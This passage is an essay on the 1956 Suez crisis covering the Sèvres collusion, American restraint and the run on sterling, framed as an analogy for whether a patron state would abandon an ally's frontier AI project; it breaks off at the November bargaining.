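# The 1956 Suez crisis, and whether a patron would abandon an ally's frontier AI project

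## What happened at Suez in 1956?

The Suez Crisis was a dispute over control of the Suez Canal that became a war in the autumn of 1956. In July Egypt nationalized the company that ran the canal. At the end of October Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt under a plan they had agreed in secret. They stopped within ten days under pressure from the United Nations, the Soviet Union and the United States. Britain and France withdrew their troops in December, and Israel left in March 1957. Students of alliances still argue about the episode because so much of the pressure on Britain and France came from the United States, their strongest ally.

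### The dam and the canal

The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. In the mid-1950s Western Europe imported about two million barrels of Middle Eastern oil a day, and about 1.2 million of those came through the canal by tanker. A Paris-based company ran the canal, and the British government was its largest shareholder. British troops had guarded the canal for decades, and the last left in June 1956.

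Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, wanted to build a dam on the Nile at Aswan. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered nearly $70 million towards it, according to HISTORY.com's *United States withdraws offer of aid for Aswan Dam* (2009). John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had agreed only reluctantly, and Nasser's recognition of Communist China in May 1956 hurt Egypt's case. By July the Egyptians had dropped their counter-proposals and were ready to accept the original terms. But Dulles told President Eisenhower that American views on the merits of the dam had "somewhat altered", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States withdrew its offer on 19 July, and Britain followed four days later.

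Nasser replied on 26 July in a speech to tens of thousands of people in Alexandria. "Today, citizens, the Suez Canal Company has been nationalized," he announced (Nasser, 1956, *Speech by President Nasser, Alexandria, July 26*). His security forces moved into the company's offices when he spoke a prearranged code word, the name of the canal's French builder, Ferdinand de Lesseps. Canal revenue would now pay for the dam. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, complained that "the Egyptian has his thumb on our windpipe".

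### Three months of diplomacy

Eden and the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, began preparing an invasion almost at once. Eisenhower tried to talk them out of it. He feared that an attack would stir up anti-Western nationalism across the region and give Moscow an opening, as Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* explains.

His method was to keep everyone negotiating. Twenty-two nations met in London in August, and eighteen of them backed international operation of the canal. The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, took the proposal to Cairo, where Nasser rejected it. Dulles then suggested an association of canal users, which a second London conference discussed. In October the dispute reached the UN Security Council, which on the 13th set out six requirements for a settlement. Meanwhile, Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, held talks in New York with his Egyptian counterpart,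 Mahmoud Fawzi, and thought they were making progress.

The U.S. State Department's official document collection, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957, Suez Crisis* (1990), gives a crude measure of the American effort. Of its 671 documents from July to December 1956, 405 come from the three months before the fighting. Britain and France could not have had much doubt about what the United States wanted.

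### The secret agreement at Sèvres

By early October Britain and France had invasion plans but no excuse for using them. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) shows from the participants' diaries, memoirs and notes that the French found one. On 14 October General Maurice Challe, deputy chief of staff of the French armed forces, presented a plan to Eden at his country residence. Israel would attack Egypt in the Sinai desert and threaten the canal. Britain and France would then step in, supposedly to separate the two sides, and occupy the canal zone.

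Eden was delighted. But in the Tripartite Declaration of 1950, Britain, France and the United States had promised to act against violations of the region's frontiers, which might have obliged them to defend Egypt. The French pointed out that the Egyptians themselves had recently said the declaration did not apply to Egypt.

David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, wanted to fight Nasser alongside two great powers, Britain and France, but he did not trust the British. He thought they might let Israel attack alone, denounce it as the aggressor and then desert it. He thought they might even fight it, since Britain had a defence treaty with Jordan and had just reminded Israel of it. So he pressed for a meeting of all three governments. They met in a private villa at Sèvres, outside Paris, from 22 to 24 October. Lloyd came for the first day and was visibly unhappy to be there. Two British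 officials came for the third.

Much of the bargaining was over how long Israel would fight alone. Under Lloyd's opening position, it would have done so for about 72 hours. Ben-Gurion feared for Tel Aviv and wanted the Royal Air Force, the only force with heavy bombers close enough, to destroy the Egyptian air force before his troops moved. They settled on a gap of no more than 36 hours. To cover it, France pledged in writing that from 29 to 31 October it would station a reinforced squadron of Mystère fighters and a squadron of fighter-bombers in Israel, and put two warships into Israeli ports.

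The resulting Protocol of Sèvres, which has seven short articles, called for Israel to launch a large attack on the evening of 29 October. The next day Britain and France would "appeal" to both sides to stop fighting and pull back ten miles from the canal, and Egypt alone would also have to accept Anglo-French occupation of key positions. Shlaim reads that last demand as meant to ensure that Egypt refused. If Egypt did not agree within twelve hours, Britain and France would attack it early on 31 October, and Israel could ignore the appeal.

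Eden was horrified to learn that anyone had written the plot down. He sent the two officials back to Paris to have the copies destroyed, but the French foreign ministry kept them waiting in a locked reception room for hours and then refused. Eden destroyed the British copy and denied the collusion for the rest of his life. The Israeli copy survived, and there has been no serious doubt about the plot since its release in 1996.

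It is harder to establish what Eden promised in private. The French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, met him in London on the evening of 23 October without officials present, and there is no official record of their talk. Anthony Nutting, a junior Foreign Office minister who opposed the plan, understood from Lloyd that Eden had assured Pineau that Israel need not fear being deserted. There is no such assurance in Lloyd's memoir.

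The conspirators gave surprisingly little thought to the Americans. According to Shlaim, the French argued that Washington was usually slow to react to events and was therefore unlikely to support an attack, while Ben-Gurion hoped it might eventually support his wider plans for the region. Nobody in Shlaim's account asks what would happen if Washington tried to stop them.

### What the attackers wanted, and what they needed from Washington

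All three wanted Nasser gone, for different reasons. Britain wanted to return the canal to international control and restore its own standing in the Arab world. At Sèvres, Lloyd defined the aim as "the conquest of the Canal Zone and the destruction of Nasser". France was fighting a rebellion in Algeria that Nasser supported, and its leaders believed the rebellion would collapse without him. Shlaim finds no solid basis for that belief.

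The encyclopedia entry *Sèvres Protocol (1956)* lists Israel's concerns as raids from Egyptian territory, the blockade of its southern port at Eilat and Egypt's large arms purchases from Czechoslovakia. Ben-Gurion also wanted land, including the coast that commands the Straits of Tiran, the narrow passage through which ships reach Eilat. He wanted a firmer alliance with France as well, and on the last day at Sèvres France agreed to build Israel a nuclear reactor.

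None of them needed American soldiers to beat Egypt, but they depended on the United States in other ways, and Britain's dependence was the most complicated. On 10 September Sir Ivone Kirkpatrick, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote to the British ambassador in Washington that if Britain lost Middle Eastern oil, its gold reserves would disappear. Without reserves, the sterling area, the group of countries that kept their own reserves in pounds, would break up. Britain could then no longer pay for its forces in Germany or perhaps for its minimum defence, and "a country that cannot provide for its defence is finished". Kirkpatrick meant this as a case for acting against Nasser. It is also a fair list of Britain's vulnerabilities to the United States, which had the dollars and spare oil that Britain would need if the canal closed.

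France relied on the United States for the defence of Western Europe and would need the same replacement oil, though Washington had less financial leverage over Paris than over London. Israel had no defence treaty with the United States, but it received American government aid and large private donations. It also needed American goodwill at the UN, where other members could propose sanctions.

### The war and the ceasefire

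Israel attacked on schedule on 29 October, with a parachute drop near the Mitla Pass, about thirty miles from the canal. The ultimatum followed on the 30th. British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt on the 31st.

American officials had not seen the attack coming. They were watching a war scare between Israel and Jordan, an uprising against Soviet control in Hungary and their own presidential election. Origins adds that they had believed friends in the three governments who assured them that no attack was coming. Eisenhower moved quickly once it came. The Security Council was deadlocked because Britain and France could both veto its resolutions, so the matter went to the General Assembly. On 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire, and it then set up an international force to stand between the armies.

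British and French paratroopers landed at the northern end of the canal on 5 November, and more troops landed by sea the next day. The Soviet Union threatened to intervene and strike London and Paris. The pound was under heavy pressure, and Washington would not help. On 6 November, the day Eisenhower won re-election, Britain accepted a ceasefire, which took effect on the 7th. France had to stop as well. Shlaim, interviewed for The Irish Times' *Revisiting the lessons of the Suez crisis nearly six decades on*, said that Britain had left the French "in the lurch".

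In purely military terms, the operation had gone well. Britain had 22 dead, France 10, Israel 172, and Egypt between 1,650 and 3,000. But Nasser was still in power, and the canal, which the Egyptians had blocked by sinking ships in it, stayed shut until March 1957.

### Leaving Egypt

Four weeks passed between the ceasefire and the withdrawal. The first UN troops reached Egypt on 15 November. On 24 November the General Assembly called on the British and French to leave "forthwith", which the American delegate interpreted as meaning in phases.

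In late November Lloyd was still looking for a way to withdraw without losing face. According to a secret memorandum in the United Nations' *Middle East* file, he suggested that he might announce a withdrawal to be completed within a fortnight, by 14 December, if certain other arrangements were in place, including a public account of the size and structure of the UN force. On 3 December he told the House of Commons that the troops could now leave "without delay", but he gave no date. His speech, in Hansard's *HC Deb 03 December 1956 vol 561 cc877-96* (1956), also presented the operation as a success that had stopped a local war, led to the creation of a UN force and exposed Russian designs. Aneurin Bevan, replying for the Labour opposition, sympathised with him for "having to sound the bugle of advance to cover his retreat". The last British and French troops left before the end of the month.

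Israel held out longer. By February 1957 it had given up much of the Sinai but still occupied Sharm el-Sheikh, at the mouth of the Gulf of Aqaba. Dulles (1957), in *Aide-memoire from Secretary of State Dulles to Ambassador Eban*, pointed out that Britain and France had complied "unconditionally" and offered that the United States would treat the Straits of Tiran as an international waterway if Israel did the same. By then there was talk of UN sanctions. Israeli forces left in March.

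### Two ways to abandon an ally

Writers on alliances use *patron* to mean the stronger state in an alliance, on which the weaker one depends for protection, money or technology. In 1956 the United States was Britain's patron, and France, with its fighters and its reactor, was acting as Israel's.

*Restraint* is a patron's effort to stop an ally from acting by persuading it, threatening it or withholding help. In early September, Eisenhower was working on a message to Anthony Eden. He told Dulles, in a note the U.S. State Department later published, that the message's only use might be to break "Anthony's apparent fixation" that delay meant catastrophe.

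*Entrapment* happens when an ally draws a state into a conflict it does not want. Eisenhower came close to entrapment in the first week of November, when he ordered the Pentagon to prepare for world war because of an invasion his allies had hidden from him.

*Extended deterrence* is a promise to respond to an attack on an ally as if it were an attack on oneself. The United States had made that promise to Britain and France in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which covered their home territory but not Egypt.

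*Abandonment* is a patron's refusal to support an ally when the ally needs it, as when Washington refused to help the pound in November while British troops were in Egypt. It is the most ambiguous of the five terms because it covers two different acts. A patron can refuse to support something the ally has chosen to do, or it can refuse to defend the ally's own territory, and a patron that does the first may not intend to do the second.

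The Protocol of Sèvres shows how a patron, in this case Britain, can limit its commitment to an ally. On 16 October, Eden told the French that Britain was bound to help Jordan if Israel attacked it. Eight days later, in the protocol's fifth article, Britain secretly agreed not to help Jordan if Jordan attacked Israel. Britain's promise to defend Jordan still stood, but it did not cover a Jordanian offensive.

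In November, Eisenhower refused to pay for the operation in Egypt, but that is poor evidence that he would have left London undefended. Still, if Kirkpatrick was right that Britain could not keep its army in Germany without financial reserves, then withholding money for long enough would have weakened Britain's defences too, whether or not the United States intended it.

The same ambiguity arises with an ally's frontier AI project, an attempt outside the patron's control to build AI systems as capable as the best in the world. If the project provoked a rival and conflicted with the patron's strategy, it is unclear whether the patron would withhold support only from the project or also from the ally's defence. Suez offers only indirect evidence, because that crisis concerned a canal and a currency.

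## Why did Washington oppose its allies' operation?

Eisenhower shared much of the purpose behind the attack on Egypt. Seven months earlier he had approved a secret plan to weaken Nasser, and in September he was still telling Eden that Nasser badly deserved a setback. He and Eden disagreed about whether force would set Nasser back and how long they could safely wait.

### The Omega memorandum

By March 1956 American officials had grievances against Nasser similar to those of Britain and France. Murphy (1956), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, complained that Nasser was accusing the United States of colonialism. He added that Egyptian radio was stirring up Jordan, with which Britain had a defence treaty, and that Egypt was active in North Africa, where France was fighting the Algerian rebellion.

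On 28 March Dulles gave Eisenhower a memorandum listing specific measures, and Eisenhower approved the new approach that day. The U.S. State Department describes the aim as strengthening ties with friendly countries and "modifying the policies of Egypt and Syria". Its officials later gave the papers the code name Omega. At first the United States and Britain would stall the talks on the Aswan dam, hold back grain and oil that Egypt had asked for, and refuse export licences for arms. These measures were mild enough to let Nasser back down without much embarrassment. If he did not change course, the two governments could shelve the dam for good and begin covert action inside Egypt.

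Eisenhower's own idea was to build up King Saud of Saudi Arabia as a rival to Nasser. He also interrupted Dulles to insist that they agree the whole plan with Eden and Lloyd, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President, White House, Washington* (1956). Parts of the plan would have harmed British interests. To win over Saud, the Americans discussed a settlement favourable to him at Buraimi, an oasis he disputed with rulers under British protection. Dulles also refused to join the Baghdad Pact, Britain's regional defence alliance. He argued that joining would require the United States to give Israel a security guarantee, which would drive out Iraq, the pact's Arab member.

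Four days later Dulles explained the arrangement to the British ambassador, Sir Roger Makins, saying that the two governments could have "extensive secret cooperation" but could not make it public (the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Secretary Dulles’ Residence, Washington, April 1, 1956* (1956)).

The cooperation continued after Egypt nationalized the canal. In *Divided We Stand*, a doctoral thesis based on British, American and Israeli papers, Lucas finds that by the autumn the United States was refusing to join Anglo-French military planning but was working with Britain on political, economic and psychological measures to overthrow the Egyptian government. This aim went further than changing Egypt's policies. If Lucas is right, Eden and Eisenhower wanted nearly the same outcome by then.

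### The argument by letter

On the morning of 31 July, five days after Nasser's speech in Alexandria, Eisenhower and his advisers discussed their fear that British military action would set off unrest in the Arab world (CVCE, *Memorandum of a meeting held in the presence of President Eisenhower*, 1956). Dulles flew to London the same day with a letter from Eisenhower to Eden. According to Klingaman's *The Suez Crisis and the American Presidential Election of 1956* (1977), Eisenhower told Eden that day to avoid force "at least until we have proved to the world" that the UN could not handle the dispute.

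Eisenhower rewrote the second page of his letter to Eden so late that it barely reached Dulles before he left. Eisenhower's secretary, Ann Whitman, noted that he feared the first version had "intimated too strongly" that he might call a special session of Congress, according to the Office of the Historian's *The London Tripartite Conversations, July 29–August 2*. Congress had adjourned on 27 July, and Eisenhower would presumably have recalled it to authorize some American part in the crisis. He therefore seems to have been removing a hint that Eden might have taken as encouragement.

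After the first London conference, Eden (1956) wrote in *Message from Anthony Eden to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis* that he had "no doubt" that "the Bear" was using Nasser, whether or not Nasser knew it. He thought the Soviet Union meant to push the West out of the Middle East and then gain a foothold in Africa. He saw threats to Wheelus Field, the American air base in Libya, to the British base at Habbaniya in Iraq, and to Britain's oil. He wrote that the West's friends in the region would not be strong enough to resist "the power of the mobs" if Nasser won again. He called the situation the most hazardous that Britain had known since 1940.

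He argued that a firm joint front might make Nasser give way without force, and that this was one reason Britain and France had to continue their military preparations. He did not call for immediate war, but he wanted to be ready to "act swiftly" once Nasser had given Menzies a final answer.

Dulles drafted a mild reply that acknowledged Eden's reason for continuing the preparations and added only that "the actual use of force is another matter". Eisenhower struck this out and wrote a much blunter paragraph. In the version sent to London on 2 September, he opens the paragraph by warning Eden that "from this point onward our views on this situation diverge" (Eisenhower, in *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*).

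Eisenhower argued that the visible preparations were already rallying support to Nasser where it had been shaky. He thought the economy of Western Europe could not long survive a drawn-out campaign and the loss of Middle Eastern oil. He also warned that an attack would unite the peoples of the Near East and North Africa, and to some extent all of Asia and Africa, against the West for a generation and perhaps a century, "particularly having in mind the capacity of the Russians to make mischief". He said American public opinion "flatly rejects the thought of using force", and he doubted that Congress would authorize even lesser measures of support. He wanted no military action considered until the UN had had its chance.

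Eden and Eisenhower both believed that the Soviet Union wanted to undermine the West in the region, and that the friendly Arab governments were too weak to defy their own crowds. Eden concluded that those governments would support Nasser if he got away with seizing the canal. Eisenhower had heard from friends in the region that they would have to support Nasser if the West attacked, "even against their better judgment". So he wanted to settle the canal dispute first and deal with Nasser later by other means. Eden thought that a settlement that left Nasser the winner would make it impossible to deal with him later.

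Eden wrote again on 6 September. Dulles revised Eisenhower's draft reply and handed it to Makins on the evening of the 8th, according to the Office of the Historian's *U.S. Involvement in the Suez Committee; the Anderson Mission to Saudi Arabia*. In a passage that the History Learning Site reproduces, Eisenhower wrote that Nasser "thrives on drama" and proposed deflating him slowly through economic pressure, Arab rivalries, a new pipeline to Turkey and more Venezuelan oil for Europe. He also acknowledged to Eden that "eventually there may be no escape from the use of force".

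In December a member of parliament asked the British government to publish Eden's September letter and Eisenhower's reply. R. A. Butler, answering for the prime minister, said "No" (Hansard (1956)).

### The users' association

Dulles first wrote down his idea for an association of canal users on 2 September, the day Eisenhower sent his blunt letter. The countries whose ships used the canal would hire their own pilots and collect the tolls themselves. By 9 September he was on his fourth draft, and the British and French soon had copies, according to the Office of the Historian's *Secretary Dulles’ Proposal For a Suez Canal Users’ Association, September 9–18*.

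Eden saw the "Users' Club" as a way to hurt Nasser financially. Even before Dulles proposed it, Eden had told Eisenhower that the Dutch and the Germans would support action over the canal dues. He later asked for American help in making the club effective (*Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower*). He wanted the many American ships that sailed under the flags of Panama and Liberia to follow the example of those under the American flag. He wrote that the Middle East had to see that Nasser was losing, or Egypt might carry out its plots in Libya, Saudi Arabia and Iraq at any moment.

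Dulles seems to have had a different use for the association. Robert Murphy, who wrote the March memorandum about Nasser, later recalled that Dulles assumed the danger of war would disappear if negotiations went on long enough. Murphy may have made a failed policy look better in hindsight, but his account fits what Eisenhower wrote on 8 September about letting the drama go out of the dispute. Klingaman concludes that American policy aimed more at stopping Britain and France than at changing Nasser's position, and so could easily look insincere to Europeans. Lucas calls his chapter on these weeks "The Illusion of SCUA", after the association's initials.

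The British and French had a legitimate grievance. Western Europe relied on the canal for oil far more than the United States, which by Klingaman's figures received only about 15 per cent of its oil imports that way. The United States had helped to start the crisis by withdrawing its offer to help fund the dam, and nobody in the State Department or Congress had foreseen Nasser's response. Dulles then spent ten weeks proposing new ways to reach a settlement while Nasser ran the canal. If Eden was right that Nasser gained with every month he survived, the delay was itself a defeat for Britain and France.

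The claim that the Americans tricked their allies is harder to accept, because Eisenhower had told Eden in writing that he meant to go slowly and had explained why. An ally can reasonably complain that its patron is wasting its time, but that doesn't entitle it to attack another country in secret.

### What October added

Eisenhower was angry by the end of October. In *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, sent on the morning of the 30th, he complained that France had given Israel more aircraft than it had admitted to, in breach of an agreement among the three Western powers. American officials had also noticed a huge jump in communications traffic between Paris and Tel Aviv. When the American ambassador to the UN asked his British colleague, Sir Pierson Dixon, to help bring the Israeli attack before the Security Council, Dixon refused and called the Tripartite Declaration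 ancient history. Eisenhower was "astonished". The United States had been denying arms to Egypt and Israel on the ground that the declaration protected them, and he thought that a signatory renouncing it should, in fairness, tell the others.

Eisenhower does not seem to have grasped the British role yet, because he was still asking Eden to help him understand what was going on. By the time his telegram reached the American embassy in London, Eden was already speaking in the House of Commons.

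At 4:54 that afternoon, Eisenhower read Dulles a draft of another letter to Eden over the telephone. Dulles thought the whole Soviet "fabric" was collapsing with the uprising in Hungary. He called it a great tragedy that the British and French were about to do "the same thing over again", and suggested a line about ending up "in the same pasture as the Soviets in Hungary". Eisenhower agreed to work it in, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30*. So American leaders were thinking about Hungary within a day of the Israeli attack. The uprising made an operation that Eisenhower already thought foolish much more embarrassing, but it cannot explain why he had opposed force since July, and he had not mentioned it in his letter that morning.

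Eisenhower did not argue from the UN Charter in his letters of 2 September and 30 October, although accounts of the crisis often give it as a reason for American opposition. The Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and the principle may well have mattered to him. In September he treated the UN as a step to take before anyone considered force. On 30 October he turned to the UN because of the Tripartite Declaration and because he feared that Egypt would otherwise ask the Soviet Union for help, "and then the Mid East fat would really be in the fire".

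The evidence that the election of 6 November influenced Washington is weaker. In these letters, Eisenhower comes closest to mentioning it on 2 September, when he writes about public opinion and Congress. The rest is inference from Klingaman's account of the campaign's politics. Most voters wanted American forces to stay out of the Middle East. On 12 August, congressional leaders of both parties endorsed a statement at the White House on keeping the canal open, which gave Eisenhower substantial backing for a negotiated settlement. Few politicians wanted to go further. Senator Joseph McCarthy called for battleships, and some Democrats spoke of appeasement and Munich without proposing an attack. When the war came, the Democrats could not condemn it vigorously, because they needed Jewish votes in the big eastern cities, and their candidate, Adlai Stevenson, had no real alternative to offer. Klingaman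 thinks the crisis guaranteed Eisenhower's re-election.

Opposing the operation helped Eisenhower in the election, but that does not mean he did it for that reason. He had opposed force when the election was more than three months away, and he kept pressing Britain to leave Egypt for weeks after he had won. The campaign probably made it easier to oppose the operation, and it may have made him less willing to be seen helping his allies. Papers from July and September already record his fears about Arab opinion and the Soviet Union, before either the election or the allies' deception could have caused them.

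### Why the warnings failed

Eisenhower's letter of 2 September made it clear that he did not approve of an attack, but much less clear what Eden should expect him to do about one. Eisenhower opposed force "at this juncture" and objected to using it "hastily". He came closest to naming a consequence when he doubted that Congress would authorize "the lesser support measures for which you might have to look to us". With hindsight that looks like a warning about money and oil, but at the time it was a forecast about Congress, and Eden could hope that the president would find a way round Congress.

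In his own draft, Eisenhower wrote that American opinion rejected force "until" every peaceful means had failed, which implied that it might accept force afterwards. The final text removed the "until", and with it that implication. Six days later, Eisenhower implied the same thing again when he remarked that there might be no escape from force.

The British had other grounds for hope. Since March the British and American governments had been plotting against Nasser together, and Dulles had told Makins that the Americans could do more in secret than they could admit. British ministers may well have discounted American disapproval after that, at least when it was public, though this is an inference. American officials gave them some reason to do so. Lucas finds that some American agencies and officials kept working with the British even during the war, while others wanted sanctions against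 them.

Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, saw Eisenhower at the White House on 25 September. Macmillan would soon be asking Washington for money, and according to Lucas he believed that Britain could not survive as a global power without a victory over Egypt. The State Department's historians could not find the American memorandum of the conversation, so the evidence for what Eisenhower said about force, if anything, is largely British testimony. Eden wrote to Eisenhower afterwards that he was delighted to hear from Macmillan that the president was "in such splendid form", then compared Nasser to Mussolini and asked for more firmness. Nothing in the message indicates that Macmillan had brought back a warning. If Eisenhower gave one, either Macmillan missed it or Eden chose not to mention it.

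But I doubt simple misunderstanding explains what Eden did next. If he had thought Eisenhower would approve, he would have had little reason to hide the plan from him or to burn the evidence.

More likely he expected Eisenhower to object and then put up with what he could no longer prevent. The French had argued much the same at Sèvres.

American efforts to restrain the allies had worked for a while. In a broadcast on 31 October, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*, Eisenhower recalled that some allies had wanted to use force at once in July, but that "our wish prevailed" through months of conferences. Lucas's chapter titles place the end of this success in mid-October. He titles the chapter on 5 to 14 October "Force Dismissed", and the one on the next fortnight, which began with General Challe's visit to Eden, "Force Resurrected". Challe brought a pretext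 for using force, and Eisenhower had not stated any penalty for acting on one.

Eisenhower's warnings were weaker because he shared Eden's aim, which let Eden treat each letter as one side of an argument between partners about timing. Eisenhower also had a reason to be vague in public. He agreed with Eden that Nasser should not doubt the West's determination, and an open threat to punish Britain would have helped Nasser. But his letters were secret, so he could have told Eden, without Nasser knowing, that Britain would get neither dollars nor oil if it attacked. Eden might have attacked anyway, given what he thought was at stake, but his chancellor would have had to plan how to pay for it.

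## How did the United States use the pound to force a withdrawal?

Britain had to pay for the war's consequences partly in dollars, and it was already spending dollars to support the pound. When it ran short in November, the United States refused to lend to it and blocked it from borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends foreign currency to member countries in difficulty. The United States ended both refusals on 3 December, the day Britain announced that its troops would leave Egypt.

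### The parity and the floor

Britain had promised to keep the pound worth $2.80, a rate called the *sterling parity*. When people wanted to sell more pounds at that price than others wanted to buy, the Bank of England bought the surplus with dollars from its reserves. The Bank could create pounds but not dollars, so it could do this only while the reserves lasted.

In practice, the Bank of England expected trouble long before Britain's reserves ran out. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, explains that since the late 1940s the Bank had tried to keep at least $2 billion in official reserves. It assumed that if they fell below this *reserve floor*, traders would think the government might have to devalue, by fixing the pound at a lower rate, or let it float. The floor mattered because holders of pounds were trying to guess what other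 holders would do, even though nothing automatic happened at $2 billion and $1.9 billion was still a lot of money.

When people doubt that a fixed exchange rate will hold, speculators can make a very good bet against it. Suppose a trader borrowed £1 million and sold it for $2.8 million. If Britain then devalued the pound to $2.50, he could buy back £1 million for $2.5 million, repay his loan and keep about $300,000. If the rate stayed at $2.80, he lost little more than interest and commission. As more traders made this bet, Britain's reserves fell faster, which made devaluation more likely and attracted more traders.

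Ordinary businesses could do the same damage without speculating. A British importer who owed dollars in January might buy them in November to be safe, while a foreign customer who owed pounds might delay paying. Bankers call these shifts in timing leads and lags. Britain had controls on moving capital abroad, but Boughton describes them as fragmented and porous.

So a run on the pound could start even though Britain was paying its way. Boughton finds that Britain's current account, which covers trade in goods and services and income from abroad, was in surplus throughout 1956 and 1957. Macmillan was gloomier at the time and forecast rough balance for the year to June 1957, but he had assumed the worst about how much oil Britain would have to buy with dollars. People were selling pounds because of the war, the blocked canal and the quarrel with Washington.

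The British government did not want to let the pound fall. According to Boughton, it thought $2.80 was about right for British trade. It also expected to buy oil for dollars while the canal was shut, and a weaker pound would have made that oil more expensive and pushed up prices. Britain had already devalued in 1949, so the government also worried about how a second devaluation would affect the sterling area. Avaro (2024) argues in *Zombie International Currency* that the members' loyalty was partly forced, since Britain used exchange controls, commercial threats and economic sanctions to keep their reserves in London. If that is right, a second devaluation would have given unwilling members a good reason to leave.

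### The reserves, month by month

Some accounts misdate the losses. The blogger eoinaldo's *A War on Two Fronts* lists $57 million in September, $84 million in October and $279 million "in the first few days of November", but only the October figure has the right date.

Macmillan gave the official figures to the House of Commons on 4 December (Hansard, 1956). The $57 million was the fall in the reserves for the whole third quarter, July to September, and the $279 million was the fall for the whole of November. The Treasury's announcement of 4 December, in Hansard's *Gold and Dollar Position* (1956), confirms the second figure and puts the reserves at $1,965 million on 30 November.

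The figures are also consistent. In July Macmillan told the House that the reserves stood at $2,385 million on 30 June (Hansard, 1956). Subtracting the three official falls from that figure gives exactly $1,965 million.

| Date in 1956 | Fall since the previous date | Reserves | Distance from the $2 billion floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | – | $2,385 million | $385 million above |
| 30 September | $57 million | $2,328 million | $328 million above |
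| 31 October | $84 million | $2,244 million | $244 million above |
| 30 November | $279 million | $1,965 million | $35 million below |

The reserves fell little in the third quarter only because Britain received a windfall from the sale of the Trinidad Oil Company. Macmillan said that the fall would otherwise have been about $230 million, so the sale added about $173 million to the reserves. Britain went to war with reserves $244 million above the floor, and most of that margin came from the sale.

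The historian Kunz (1990) breaks November down further. On 7 November, officials told Macmillan that the month's losses so far came to $85 million. The total did not reach $200 million until the 16th. (Macmillan had told the Cabinet on 6 November that about $280 million had gone in a week, which may be how a month's losses came to be squeezed into a few days.)

By these figures, about $194 million of November's loss, or 70 per cent, came after the first week, by which time Britain had stopped fighting. On the 16th the reserves were still about $44 million above the floor. If the remaining loss was spread evenly over the rest of the month, they fell below the floor on about the 24th. The loss was probably less even than that, because Kunz finds the first signs of heavy selling in New York on the 20th and 21st.

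More bills were due in December. Britain had run a deficit of £24 million in November with the European Payments Union, through which Western European countries settled their trade, and had to pay three-quarters of it, about $50 million, in gold or dollars. On 31 December it owed about $143 million to the United States and $38 million to Canada on its post-war loans. Paying all three in full would reduce the reserves to roughly $1.73 billion by the new year, even without further selling of sterling.

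### Where Britain could find dollars

Boughton writes that Macmillan first hoped for direct American help. He had an American mother and greatly valued his friendships in Washington. If that help didn't come, he expected to turn to the IMF, which he considered apolitical.

Each IMF member has a quota, which sets how much it can borrow. Britain's was $1.3 billion. An *IMF drawing* is money that a member takes at once, and a *stand-by arrangement* is credit agreed in advance that the member can draw if needed. Britain could borrow a modest sum almost automatically, but the terms were stricter for larger amounts. The Fund had little experience of large loans, because it had lent only occasionally and in small amounts since 1947.

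The Fund also had a rule against lending to finance a "large and sustained" outflow of capital, because its founders wanted to save its limited money for supporting trade. This put Britain in an awkward position, because the Fund was not allowed to finance a large and sustained run on the pound, and Boughton points out that the Bank of England could cope with a smaller or shorter one on its own. Egypt, France and Israel also borrowed from the Fund during the crisis, but their loans were conventional and did not raise this problem.

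Britain could get the sum it wanted only if the Fund's Executive Board stretched the rules. Britain was the second-largest member and expected special treatment, but the United States was the largest, and Boughton concludes that success would depend "almost entirely on U.S. support". Washington could also cite the rule as a respectable technical reason to object, without mentioning Egypt.

The British government had one large dollar asset of its own, a holding of American securities, mostly shares in industrial and commercial companies. Macmillan valued it in December at between $750 million and $1 billion. The government preferred to borrow against these securities rather than sell them, but the obvious lenders were American public bodies.

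### Macmillan's soundings

American leaders were discussing Britain's need for dollars well before the war. On 10 September Dulles told Eisenhower by telephone that the French ambassador had asked for help in finding dollars, in case France had to reroute its ships and buy American oil. He said the British were in a worse position but were "not holding out their hands". Eisenhower replied that Congress would have to provide the money. According to the U.S. State Department's transcript, Dulles then suggested that the United States could help the British by waiving the interest on their loan.

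Macmillan went to Washington later that month for the annual IMF and World Bank meetings. He sounded out George Humphrey, the American treasury secretary, about help for the pound. Humphrey promised nothing, but Boughton writes that Macmillan went home confident that his American friends would help him maintain "the strength of sterling".

Macmillan had another private talk on the same trip, with Dulles on 25 September. The secretary of state recorded in *Memorandum of a Conversation* (Dulles, 1956) that he hoped "nothing drastic" would happen through British action that might hurt Eisenhower's chances of re-election, and that he told Macmillan so. Macmillan recalled that the Americans had been helpful at the time of a British election and said he would bear that in mind. A man who wanted to be optimistic could easily have heard this as a request to wait until the election on 6 November.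 Britain began bombing Egypt six days before then.

In October Macmillan did nothing more about a loan, although the Cabinet was preparing for war and the reserves were slowly falling. This is hard to defend, because he could have asked for a credit while the losses were still moderate and no British troops were in Egypt. He may have feared that a request would draw attention to the pound's weakness, as he certainly feared in November. He may also have feared that Humphrey would ask what the money was for.

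On 30 October he warned the Cabinet that Britain might have to rely on American economic help and could not afford to alienate Washington more than was "absolutely necessary", according to The Spectator (1996). The bombing started the next day. On 1 November, Kunz reports, Dulles told his brother Allen, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency, that Britain and France would soon come under economic pressure.

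### The bargaining in November

Macmillan assumed the ceasefire would be enough to get him help, but Boughton and Kunz agree that he was wrong. The UN resolution of 2 November called for a withdrawal as well as a ceasefire, and the Americans meant to hold Britain to both.

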